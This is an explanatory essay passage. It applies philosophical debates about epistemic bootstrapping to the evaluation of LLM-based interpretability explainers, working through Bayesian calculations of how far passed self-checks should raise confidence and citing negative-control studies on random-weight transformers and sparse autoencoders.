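Barnett gives another argument for the fourth link. If the gauge has five possible readings, one that picked a reading at random would be right ten days in a row about once in ten million times. So if Roxanne were justified in believing that her gauge had been right ten times, it would be unreasonable for her to stay undecided about whether it was reliable. The problem with her reasoning must therefore arise before she generalises from the ten readings.

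Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think Weisberg bans too much. Drawing on an older debate in the philosophy of science, they argue that fairly modest restrictions on this type of reasoning would be enough to block Roxanne's argument. An argument that fails the crossing-out test needs a closer look, but if Douven and Kelp are right, not every argument that feeds intermediate conclusions back into its evidence is bad.

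*Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup 2012) diagnoses a generalised form of epistemic circularity and criticises recent attempts to accept knowledge gained by bootstrapping. Barnett reads Kallestrup as also rejecting the last link, but in terms of knowledge rather than justification. This leaves open whether Roxanne is justified in believing that her gauge is reliable, since she might be justified without knowing it. A diagnosis that appeals to circularity also has to distinguish harmful circles from harmless ones. Titelbaum doubts that using a process to help establish its own reliability is always vicious, since part of our justification for trusting perception seems to come from past perceptions.

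### Investigations that cannot lose

Titelbaum's own suggestion starts from an old idea: if an investigation can't undermine a claim, it can't support it either. He makes this precise for a person who knows at time 1 that she will investigate a proposition $p$ by time 2. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for what is justified for her at each time, and $K_1$ for what she knows at time 1. The investigation is "no-lose" if all of these hold:

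$$\neg J_1\,p \qquad\quad K_1[\neg J_2\,\neg p] \qquad\quad K_1[p \rightarrow J_2\,p]$$

She has no justification for $p$ yet. She knows that by time 2 she will have no justification for thinking $p$ false, and that if $p$ is true, she will have justification for believing it. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification does not permit such investigations, except in a few special cases such as those involving memory loss.

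His example is a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to describe his conquests. If the rumour is true, the jester will tell true stories, and if it is false, he will invent convincing ones. The king therefore knows in advance that he will hear nothing to suggest that the rumour is false. Even if the rumour and every story are true, it would be absurd to say that the king now has a good reason to believe the rumour, since he ordered the evidence himself.

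Roxanne is in the same position if bootstrapping works and she knows that it does. Before she first looks at the gauge, she knows that every comparison will be a match. Titelbaum supposes that her brother drives the car or adds some fuel each day. Otherwise, she might detect a bad gauge from erratic readings, such as a rise after a long drive.

Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and rejected it. He pointed out that the process by which a person knows she is conscious can't give any other answer, yet there is nothing wrong with it. Titelbaum replies that this case doesn't meet his first condition, because there is never a time when she can run the process but lacks justification for believing that she is conscious. He also doesn't object to an investigation just because it is bound to succeed. Someone who drills where there is oil just below the surface will find it, but she doesn't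 know in advance that the drilling can't count against her.

In Titelbaum's view, a non-sceptical theory can avoid no-lose investigations only by giving up either closure or externalism, the view that a belief's justification can depend on facts the believer has no access to. Someone assessing an explainer can leave that question open and ask whether the team could have known, before collecting any data, that no result would count against the explainer.

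If a source was bound to pass a test of its own reliability, that is a serious objection to the test, but a test the source could have failed isn't necessarily a good one. Barnett describes an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer wrongly and fools answer at random. Raymond, a visitor, asks a man whether he is a knight, and the man says yes. Barnett calls this self-verification to distinguish it from bootstrapping. Half of the fools would have said no, so the answer gives Raymond good reason to doubt that the man answers at random. But every knave would say yes too, so it gives him no reason to think the man is a knight rather than a knave. If Raymond began by thinking the three types equally likely, he should now think there is a 40% chance that the man is a knight, a 40% chance that he is a knave and a 20% chance that he is a fool.

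Asking GPT-4o-mini to check its own labels is much more like Raymond's question than like Roxanne's notebook. The model might reject some of them, so a high approval rate is some evidence against random labelling, but not against a consistent misreading, which would lead the model to approve its mistakes.

### Trusting the gauge in the first place

Barnett thinks the error is in Roxanne's first step. He rejects credulism, so on his view she isn't justified in believing on day one that the tank is full, because she has no evidence that the gauge is reliable. Her later steps inherit this problem but don't add a new one. Using a questionable source to assess its own reliability is, for Barnett, just one example of the mistake of relying on it at all.

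His explanation covers the variant with a single reading as well as the original. But he also shows, with two more characters, that a rule against believing an unchecked source is too weak for some cases. Alice knows that her informant is either a perfectly reliable knight or a knave who is always wrong, and considers the two equally likely. When he tells her it will rain, she becomes slightly more confident of rain, and therefore slightly more confident that he is a knight. She never comes to believe either claim, so she doesn't break the rule, but she is still bootstrapping on a small scale.

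In an example Barnett adapts from Weisberg, Charles knows from the start that his barometer is reliable, but not whether it is right 95% of the time or always. Each day he becomes certain that the reading is correct. After a hundred days he has recorded a hundred correct readings, and he concludes that the barometer is perfect. Even the stronger version of Cohen's principle wouldn't rule out his reasoning, because he knew before his first reading that the barometer was reliable.

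To deal with both cases, Barnett replaces belief with degrees of confidence. When a person has no special reason to expect one answer rather than the other, her confidence in a source's report should equal the source's expected reliability, an average of the reliabilities it might have, weighted by how likely each one is. Charles thinks 95% and 100% equally likely, so his confidence in a reading should be

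$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = 0.975$$

When he treats the reading as certain, he assumes more than his evidence allows, and a hundred days later he mistakes the results of that assumption for evidence that the barometer is perfect. For Alice, the average of 0 and 1 is one half, so the forecast should not have changed her mind about the rain.

People who work with explainer models could realistically make Charles's mistake. Suppose a careful human audit has shown that an explainer's labels are right at least 90% of the time. A team would be justified in relying on those labels for many purposes, but not in using them as an answer key to conclude that the explainer's true accuracy is 99%.

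Ordinary drivers trust their gauges without checking them, but this is a weak objection to Barnett because they have evidence that Roxanne lacks. They know that manufacturers test gauges and that cars whose gauges read "empty" soon stop. A more serious objection is that Barnett's demand would undermine perception and memory if it applied to them. He limits it to external sources, such as other people and instruments, and suggests that people may be entitled to trust their own faculties without checking them first. Whether or not that distinction holds in general, an explainer model is clearly an external source. His diagnosis is the most useful one for judging explainers, because it requires evidence before anyone relies on the first label and also covers overconfidence in a source already known to be fairly good.

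### Philosophers who accept bootstrapping

A few philosophers accept Roxanne's conclusion. Van Cleve (2003), in *Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?*, argues that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. If people had to know that a source was reliable before they could learn anything from it, they could never begin, so he prefers to accept that knowledge can be easy to get. Barnett finds this unattractive at first sight but leaves open that we may be forced to accept it. Titelbaum is willing to consider accepting it to avoid scepticism, though he has a much deeper objection to no-lose investigations.

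Bergmann (2004) endorses only some bootstrapping. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that it can't restore trust in a source once a person has a reason to doubt it. Someone who suspects that her colour vision is faulty, for example, has lost her justification for the beliefs about colour that she would need as premises. Markie (2005) and Pryor (2004) suggest that circular arguments may fail only as attempts at persuasion. On the encyclopedia's account, this can't explain Roxanne's case, because nobody doubts her gauge or needs persuading. Roxanne doesn't know whether the gauge is reliable, and watching the needle seems a poor way to find out.

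Van Cleve's argument is strongest for sources that people can't do without. It gives Roxanne no reason to skip checking her gauge with the dipstick. Even if he is right, Alston's crystal-ball objection applies to her notebook, since a driver with a broken gauge could have recorded just as many matches.

### Three ways of checking an explainer

People who report that an explainer has passed a check may be describing very different procedures. Each of the three below can be compared to a way of checking a fuel gauge.

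| Check on the explainer | Counterpart with the gauge | What the answers are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's own readings serve as the record of truth | Roxanne compares the needle with her belief about the tank | The source itself |
| One model writes labels and uses them to predict measured activity | Roxanne notes each reading in a private shorthand, then uses her notes to predict what a dipstick will show | The dipstick, or the recorded activations |
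| Success on activity claims counts as success on role claims | A dipstick confirms the fuel level, so Roxanne also trusts the car's display of how far it can still go | The dipstick for the fuel level, and nothing for the distance |

#### The explainer's readings as the record of truth

Suppose a team has an explainer describe 200 internal states of a subject model and saves the descriptions as a reference set. Months later, another team wants to measure the explainer's accuracy. It runs the explainer on the same states, finds that 194 of the new descriptions agree with the reference set, and reports an accuracy of 97%.

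This is bootstrapping, although the delay and the six disagreements make it look like a real test. Both sets of descriptions came from the explainer, whose output varies a little from run to run, just as Roxanne might get two slightly different readings from a trembling needle. The 97% measures how consistently the explainer describes the same state. Consistency matters, because an explainer that gave a different description each time could hardly be reliable. But an explainer that mislabelled every exaggeration state as "sarcasm" would be just as consistent, so the 97% doesn't show that the descriptions are correct.

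Weisberg's diagnosis identifies the problem quickly, because without the explainer's output the team has only 200 lists of numbers with no descriptions attached. Titelbaum's test needs more care, because low agreement would have counted against the explainer. The team should apply the test to the specific error it is worried about, a consistent misreading. It could have known in advance that such an error would not lower the score, so the comparison could not have exposed it.

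#### One model writes and judges the labels

Korznikov and colleagues' test belongs in the second row. The team compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with recorded activations, so the score could have been poor, as it was for the smallest dense model. The test therefore avoids the fault that Barnett finds in Roxanne's reasoning, and using one model in two roles does not make it circular.

Notes can pass this test and still mislead another reader. Suppose Roxanne writes "half" in her notebook whenever the fuel gauge reads a quarter, and always reads it back as a quarter. Her predictions will agree with the dipstick every time, which is good evidence that the gauge follows the fuel and that her notes preserve the information. But a friend who borrowed the car and the notebook would expect twice as much fuel as there was.

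If GPT-4o-mini used the word "sarcasm" consistently but in a private sense, its labels would get the same scores as if it used the word normally. A team reasons circularly if it treats a high score as evidence of normal usage but would not count any score as evidence of private usage. The prediction test itself is not circular.

#### From activity to role

The third procedure can begin with an excellent test. Suppose human readers and a different model confirm that a neuron is active on full stops and almost nowhere else. The activity claim is then very well supported. The team then reports that the neuron causes the subject model to begin the next word with a capital letter, and it cites the explainer's record on activity claims as evidence for this claim about the neuron's effect.

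Roxanne does the same thing when she trusts the display of remaining distance because a month of dipstick readings matched her fuel gauge. The distance depends on how fast the engine uses fuel, which a dipstick doesn't measure. The readings give her good reason to trust the gauge about the fuel level, but nobody has checked the distance display.

In Vogel's example, Roxanne concludes that her gauge was "reading accurately". In retelling it, Titelbaum says only that the reading "matches" the level in the tank, because accuracy suggests a causal connection, which Roxanne can't deduce just from the reading and the level agreeing. He notes that if his gauge's needle points to a half and half of a university's first-year students are women, the gauge isn't measuring the students. Similarly, a label can match a neuron's activity without identifying what the neuron does.

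The inference from activity to role is not circular. It generalises from one kind of claim to another, which might be reasonable if experiments had shown that explainers that get activity right usually get roles right too. Huang and colleagues' intervention tests provide little evidence of this, although single neurons may have been the wrong units to change. Without better evidence, the role claim is unsupported, even though the team has now supported the activity claim. If the team then asks the explainer whether the role follows from the activity, and treats the answer as settling the matter, it is repeating the first procedure.

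### Signs to look for

- **The explainer supplies its own answer key.** Trace each supposedly correct answer back to whoever or whatever produced it. If the trail ends at the explainer, the result is bootstrapping, even if the answers are months old or the agreement is below 100%. A useful question is whether an explainer that was wrong in the same way every time would have received the same score.
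- **One model writes and reads the labels.** The correct answers come from recorded activations, and the report may include low scores for other subject models, but no person or different model has used the labels. Imagine replacing every label with a code word whose meaning only the judge knows. If the score would stay the same, it is evidence about prediction and no evidence about what the labels mean to a human reader.
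- **A claim about activity turns into a claim about role.** Compare the verbs in the description of the test with those in the conclusion. A test that recorded where a feature "is active" can't by itself support a conclusion that the feature "causes", "suppresses" or "decides" something. Look for an experiment in which someone changed the feature and observed the subject model's output.

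## Calculating how far a passed check should raise confidence

When an explainer passes a check it could have failed, the pass is some evidence that it is right. How much evidence depends on how likely it was to pass even if it was wrong. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. The calculation shows that repeating a check that can't detect a shared misreading soon stops raising confidence.

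### The likelihood ratio

Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the explainer is right and $W$ the hypothesis that it is wrong. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{pass})}{P(W \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid R)}{P(\text{pass} \mid W)}$$

The odds that the explainer is right after it passes a check equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of passing if the explainer is right divided by the chance of passing if it is wrong. For example, a ratio of 4 raises a probability of 0.5 (even odds) to 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1), while a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged.

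For the ratio to be large, the result has to be surprising if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of Einstein's theory, which implied that the Sun deflects light. Astronomers observed the deflection during the 1919 solar eclipse. The result surprised physicists, who considered it a significant confirmation of the theory.

Roxanne's ten days of fuel-gauge readings have a ratio of 1, because her method is certain to produce ten matches whether or not the gauge works. Using only the needle positions doesn't help. As Barnett points out, without independent evidence about the tank she has no reason to think a reliable gauge is more likely than an unreliable one to read "full". If she considers all five positions equally likely in both cases, any particular series of ten readings has a probability of $(1/5)^{10}$ in both.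 Each match with a dipstick would have a ratio of about 5, because a gauge that is right 99.9% of the time matches the dipstick about five times as often as one that picks a position at random.

A source's statement about itself can have a ratio above 1. In Barnett's variant of Raymond's case, Carol meets a man who is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. She asks whether he is a knight, and he says yes. A knight would always say this, and a fool would say it half the time, so the ratio is 2, and the probability that he is a knight rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

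If the same man says that a stranger is a knight, and the stranger was also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, the ratio is 3 and the probability that the stranger is a knight rises to 3/4. The man is just as reliable about himself as about the stranger, but when he calls someone a knight, he is more likely to be wrong if he is talking about himself. This is because a fool's only possible mistake about himself is to say he is a knight, while he can also be wrong about a stranger by calling a knight a fool.

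### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose GPT-4o-mini labels a neuron "sarcasm", and a team thinks there are three possibilities. GPT-4o-mini then acts as judge and checks the label by using it to sort a new batch of texts. The label passes if the judge sorts enough of them correctly.

| Hypothesis | What the neuron responds to | Prior probability | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
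| Right | Sarcasm | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Shared misreading | Exaggeration, which explainer and judge both call "sarcasm" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Detectable error | Exclamation marks | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A correct "sarcasm" label sometimes fails the check because the judge makes mistakes, and the same label sometimes passes for a neuron that responds to exclamation marks because many sarcastic texts contain them. A shared misreading passes as often as a correct label because the judge applies the word "sarcasm" to exactly the texts that activate the neuron.

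In a set of 1,000 labels with these proportions, the check passes 450 of the 500 correct labels, 180 of the 200 shared misreadings, and 120 of the 300 detectable errors. Of the 750 labels that pass, 450 are correct, so one pass raises the probability that a label is correct from 0.5 to 0.6.

The odds form gives the same answer. Of the 500 wrong labels, 300 pass, a rate of 0.6, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 by this ratio gives odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 0.60.

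Suppose the label passes ten times, each time on a fresh batch of texts. The correct probability is then 0.714. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for every pass would wrongly give $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$, a probability of 0.983.

| Passes in a row | Using a ratio of 1.5 every time | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.659 |
| 3 | 0.771 | 0.688 |
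| 5 | 0.884 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.714 |

The pass rate of 0.6 for wrong labels is an average over two kinds of error, and each pass changes the mixture, so it is a mistake to treat "wrong" as a single hypothesis with a fixed pass rate. Before the first check, shared misreadings account for 40% of the probability that the label is wrong. After one pass they account for 60%, because detectable errors are much less likely to pass. A wrong label is now more likely to pass again, so the second pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.29. By the tenth pass, shared misreadings account for nearly all the remaining probability of error, and the ratio is barely above 1.

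To calculate the correct figure, keep the hypotheses separate and multiply each prior by its own pass rate ten times:

$$P(R \mid \text{10 passes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.3 \times 0.4^{10}} \approx 0.714$$

This assumes that, under each hypothesis, one pass doesn't make the next more likely. If the team reuses the same texts, that assumption fails, and the extra passes may raise confidence even less.

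### Adding one intervention

After ten passes, the team tries a different check. It forces the neuron to a high value while the subject model continues neutral sentences, and human readers who don't know which sentences the team altered judge whether the continuations have become sarcastic. Suppose this check succeeds with probability 0.8 if the label is right and 0.2 if it is a shared misreading. It can fail when the label is right because a neuron can be active on sarcasm without making the model produce it, and it can succeed when the label is a misreading because exaggerated text sometimes sounds sarcastic.

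Success has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it raises the odds that the label is right rather than a misreading from 2.5 to 10, and the probability that it is right from 0.714 to 0.909. Failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which lowers the odds to 0.625 and the probability to 0.385. The detectable errors are by now so improbable that their success rate hardly affects either result.

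The intervention would be useful even without the judge. If it also succeeds 20% of the time for detectable errors, a single success raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, which is higher than any number of passes from the judge can raise it. However, the benefit depends on who reads the continuations. If GPT-4o-mini read them and again called exaggeration "sarcasm", success could be just as likely under a shared misreading as under a correct label, and the ratio between those two hypotheses would again be 1.

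### The ceiling

In the example, the probability after any number of passes stays below 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. The reason is quite general. Let $S$ be the shared misreading and $E$ any record of the judge's verdicts, including failures. If $E$ is equally likely under $R$ and $S$, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so their relative odds never change:

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(S)}$$

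Whatever probability the two hypotheses have between them after $E$, the share belonging to $R$ is therefore the same as before:

$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(R)}{P(R) + P(S)} \times P(R \text{ or } S \mid E)$$

The last factor can't be greater than 1, so

$$P(R \mid E) \leq \frac{P(R)}{P(R) + P(S)}$$

Without an independent check, repeated passes can raise confidence only to the prior share of "right" among the hypotheses that the judge can't tell apart. They do so by ruling out the errors the judge can detect. A stricter judge rules these out in fewer passes but doesn't raise the limit. If the judge passed detectable errors at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.4, confidence would reach 0.711 after only two passes.

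The ceiling depends on the prior for a shared misreading. In the table below, the prior for "right" stays at 0.5, so any change in the prior for a shared misreading is offset by an equal and opposite change in the prior for detectable errors.

| Prior for shared misreading | Prior for detectable error | After one pass | Ceiling | Ceiling, then a successful intervention | Ceiling, then a failed intervention |
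|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.976 | 0.714 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.714 | 0.909 | 0.385 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.529 | 0.556 | 0.833 | 0.238 |

The judge's verdicts can justify considerable confidence if shared misreadings are rare, but even a perfect series of passes leaves the odds barely better than even if such misreadings are the most likely kind of error.

Barnett reaches a closely related result in discussing Descartes, who tried to use reason to show that reason is reliable. DeRose had defended Descartes by pointing out that a faculty might turn out to undermine itself, so there is some evidence that it is reliable if it doesn't. Barnett replied that Descartes also worried that a demon had made his reason systematically wrong, and we would expect a systematically wrong faculty to indicate falsely that it is reliable.

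His model works like Raymond's question, where the man's answer made "knight" and "knave" more likely by the same amount. The chance that the man's next answer is correct stays at 1/2. If the man could repeat the claim, and a fool would answer at random each time, the probability that he is a knight would rise towards 1/2 but never exceed it. The possibility that he is a knave sets this ceiling, just as the possibility of a shared misreading set the earlier one.

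The ceiling also limits what a more favourable view of circular evidence can support. According to *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, someone with a rich body of testimony from one witness can use it critically to gauge the witness's reliability, and this kind of bootstrapping is benign. Similarly, a critical reader might check whether an explainer's labels contradict one another. A careless explainer is more likely to produce contradictions, so finding none is evidence against carelessness (a likelihood ratio above 1), but not against a consistent misreading.

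The ceiling is exact only if the two pass rates are equal. If a shared misreading passed at 0.85 instead of 0.9, each pass would be slight evidence for the correct label, and in principle enough passes could establish it. But with a ratio of only 1.06 per pass, it would take 25 passes to match one successful intervention. The team would also have to know that the rates differ, and might need to test several hundred correct labels and several hundred misread ones to find out. If they could assemble that collection, they would already have another way to find shared misreadings.

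The misreading could also have the higher pass rate, for instance if the judge recognises exaggeration more easily than sarcasm. If the misreading's pass rate were 0.95, the label's probability would be only 0.593 after ten passes, and further passes would lower it.

### The priors are guesses

Nobody has counted how often GPT-4o-mini and its judge share a misreading, so the 0.2 is a guess. More passes make the choice of prior matter less only for the detectable errors, so the reply Bayesians often give, that evidence gradually outweighs the prior, does not fully answer this complaint. Suppose a sceptic gives "right" a prior of just 0.1, shared misreading 0.04 and detectable error 0.86. Ten passes raise her confidence in "right" to 0.713, almost exactly the team's final figure, because she, like the team, started out thinking "right" was two and a half times as likely as a shared misreading.

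Passed checks don't shrink disagreement about the misreading itself. Two people who both begin at 0.5 for "right", but give the misreading 0.05 and 0.4, will be at 0.909 and 0.556 for "right" after the same ten passes, so they now disagree about "right" as well.

This makes the priors worth stating even when they are rough. A reader can also run the calculation backwards. To reach a probability $t$ from the judge's verdicts alone, a team has to accept that

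$$\frac{P(S)}{P(R)} \leq \frac{1 - t}{t}$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 1/19. A team that claims 95% confidence on this basis has therefore assumed that, before the first check, a correct label was at least 19 times as likely as a shared misreading. The reader can ask what supports that assumption without choosing a prior herself.

The pass rates are less of a problem because a team can measure some of them. The team can estimate how often the judge passes detectable errors by giving the judge deliberately wrong labels, or by running the whole procedure on a subject model that has learned nothing.

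### Reliability comes in degrees

No real explainer is simply right or wrong. It might label 60% of neurons correctly, and the question is usually how high that percentage is. The calculation carries over if the hypotheses become shares of a large set of labels. Let $\theta$ be the share that are correct and $\sigma$ the share that are shared misreadings, with detectable errors making up the rest. With the pass rates from the example, the overall pass rate is

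$$0.9(\theta + \sigma) + 0.4(1 - \theta - \sigma) = 0.4 + 0.5(\theta + \sigma)$$

Suppose the team scores enough labels to know that the overall pass rate is 0.75. It can then calculate that $\theta + \sigma = 0.7$, but not the two values separately. If there are no shared misreadings, 70% of all labels are correct, as are 84% of those that passed. If 20% of labels are shared misreadings, those figures fall to 50% and 60%. The pass rate is even compatible with no label being correct. Scoring more labels would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how it is divided.

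In the meantime, the team can use Barnett's expected reliability, the weighted average he applied to Charles's barometer. If the team thinks the share of correct labels is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, its confidence in a randomly chosen label should be 0.6. An observed pass rate of 0.75 should not change this, because that rate is equally likely in both cases.

Expected reliability also determines how much a single report should change our confidence. Suppose a source with expected reliability $e$ answers a yes-or-no question and is equally prone to error in either direction. Barnett derives a likelihood ratio of $e/(1-e)$ for its answer. If the expected reliability is 3/4, the ratio is 3. If it is 1/2, the ratio is 1, and the answer should not change our confidence at all.

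### What the calculation assumes about evidence

A deeper objection is that Bayes' rule can't settle the dispute about bootstrapping, because much of the dispute is about what a person may treat as evidence. The calculation above counts against Roxanne because it treats only the needle positions as her evidence. But on the theories that Vogel and Cohen criticise, she also knows each day how much fuel is in the tank, and a defender might say that this knowledge is part of her evidence. Her evidence on the first day would then be that the needle pointed to full and the tank was full. A reliable gauge makes this about five times as likely as a random one does, and after ten days the combined ratio is nearly ten million, so Bayes' rule would support her conclusion.

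Barnett assumes that someone who knows how often a source is right should have exactly that much confidence in its next answer, and derives the rule about expected reliability from that assumption. A credulist who thinks an unchecked source can justify more confidence than its expected reliability has to reject some step of the derivation, but may be willing to do so.

In an abstract listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'bootstrapping'*, Nair (2019) argues that dogmatists, who hold that perceptual experience can justify some beliefs directly, can avoid approving of bootstrapping only by giving up a principle about the structure of justification called cut. Roughly, the principle is that if some evidence supports a first conclusion, and the evidence and that conclusion together support a second, then the evidence alone supports the second. This choice doesn't arise in the worked example, because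 its calculations update only on the observed results and never add an inferred conclusion to the evidence.

Despite its title, *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* (Douven and Meijs, 2006) extends Clark Glymour's theory of how evidence confirms scientific theories, so its degrees of confirmation don't apply directly to Roxanne's case.

The choice of evidence is much less controversial for explainer models. The team observed the judge's verdicts, the recorded activations and the result of the intervention. It did not observe that the neuron responds to sarcasm, and before any check, its only basis for that claim was the explainer's label. Treating the label as evidence of its own truth would mean trusting the explainer by default.

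Some critics go further and question the use of probabilities at all. *Not Bayes* argues that attempts to prove that rational belief must follow the probability calculus are circular. One example is the Dutch book argument, according to which a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. *Not Bayes* claims that the argument's assumptions already contain those rules.

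If this is right, the exact figures in the worked example depend on a framework that nobody can prove without circularity. But the case for an independent check needs only one part of it, the principle that a result gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another if it was equally likely under both. A person can accept that principle without assigning a number to any belief.

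## Testing the scoring procedure on models that have learned nothing

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also runs a negative control, which means running the test on samples that contain no virus. If many of those samples come back positive, a positive result from a patient is weak evidence of infection. To run a negative control on an explainer, a team carries out every step of the procedure in a case where the thing it claims to have found is absent, and checks whether the score falls. The control's pass rate estimates the chance of passing when the claim is false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

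One of the comparisons in the sparse-transformer study is guessing, which only shows how well a judge does with no information. A model with random weights still responds to its input, so testing a judge on one shows how well the judge can do when the activations contain plenty of information but none of it comes from training.

### Random versions of Pythia

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.

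| Version | Weights | Does a token always enter as the same list of numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | Yes |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights, before any training | Yes |
| Re-randomised, new embeddings | Random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix | Yes |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | The same, but the input and output embeddings keep their trained values | Yes |
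| Noise input | As trained | No, each occurrence gets fresh random numbers |

The team trained separate sparse autoencoders on each version, at every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. Llama 3.1 70b then wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder and judged the labels. The main score was from a variant of detection called fuzzing, in which the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. The team reported this score as an AUC, where chance is 0.5.

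In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for noise input stayed near chance. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. The random versions scored worse in the smallest model, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023) that such scores could be used to distinguish trained from random transformers with only one layer. Heap and colleagues also varied the autoencoder's settings and trained some autoencoders on ten times as much text, and got similar results.

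### Why a random network gets good labels

A random network doesn't erase the patterns in its input. Suppose an activation $x$ is a mixture of a few active causes, such as which word is present, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a mostly empty list of causes, $D$ mixes them together and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

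This is a different mixture of the same causes, and an autoencoder may still be able to separate them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which seemed to make the activations even sparser in small experiments. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of text or add to it.

They expected random networks to yield simpler features, and measured this by how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Take the texts on which a feature is most active, and let $p_v$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $v$. The entropy is

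$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

This measure is zero for a feature that is active on a single token and rises as the feature's activity spreads across more tokens. In trained models it increased in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In the random versions it was usually lower and did not increase with depth.

The paper prints two randomly sampled features from each of eight layers of the largest model. The averages below were calculated from those examples and are only a rough guide, because each row covers 16 features. The entropies appear to use a rescaled version of the formula.

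| Version of Pythia-6.9b | Average fuzzing score | Features scoring at least 0.8 | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 10 of 16 | 0.33 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 13 of 16 | 0.12 |
| Re-randomised, new embeddings | 0.87 | 13 of 16 | 0.09 |
| Noise input | 0.49 | 0 of 16 | 0.54 |

Many of the random features activate on a single token. One activates on "vegetables" and scored 0.960, and another activates on the ampersand and scored 1.000. Features like these are easy to describe, which may be why the random versions did slightly better than the trained one in this small sample.

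Entropy can't measure abstractness by itself, since the noise-input features have the highest entropy and no pattern. A group of features with both high entropy and high scores distinguished the trained model. One such feature, in the middle of the network, is active on many different numbers used as identifiers, such as those in street addresses. It has an entropy of 0.414 and a score of 0.957.

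### What the overlap shows

The overlap shows that a high score doesn't distinguish features the model learned to compute from patterns already present in the text. It isn't evidence that labels are generally false, because "vegetables" and "ampersand" are true claims about activity, even though the networks they describe have learned nothing.

The printed examples allow a rough calculation. Suppose a team takes a score of 0.8 as a pass and claims that a feature reflects learned computation. Of the 32 features from the two re-randomised models, 26 pass, a rate of 0.81. If features of a trained model that merely follow the text pass equally often, the likelihood ratio can't be higher than

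$$\frac{1}{0.81} \approx 1.23$$

because even learned features can't pass more than 100% of the time. A pass would then raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.55 at most. The same pass is strong evidence for the more modest claim that the feature's activity follows some pattern in the text, since none of the 16 noise-input features reached 0.8.

Some high-scoring labels are also wrong as activity claims. One random feature is labeled "Polite expressions of gratitude" and has a score of 0.946, but in the five texts printed beside the label, the feature responds to the fragment "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". The explainer may have seen the fragment in "merci beaucoup". This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

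Testing on random weights also can't show how often the explainer and judge share a misreading, since the two could misread features of trained and random models in the same way. A negative control estimates the pass rate only for the kind of false claim it creates.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

A feature might also owe its good label to the autoencoder. To test this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the subject models trained and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. Three of the team also wrote the sparse-transformer study. They made three baselines:

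- In the frozen decoder, the directions that rebuild the activation stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stay random, and only the activation threshold and the decoder can learn.

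The main experiments used Google's Gemma-2-2B, with further tests on another of its layers and on Llama-3-8B. For the label scores, GPT-4o-mini described 200 random features from each autoencoder, using up to 15 texts that strongly activated each feature. It then classified 100 new texts per feature, half of which activated the feature. With BatchTopK, a common type of autoencoder, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

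The team ran three other tests. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations the autoencoder can rebuild. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, with 0.5 for guessing. Editing swaps feature values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same. These are the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs:

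| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
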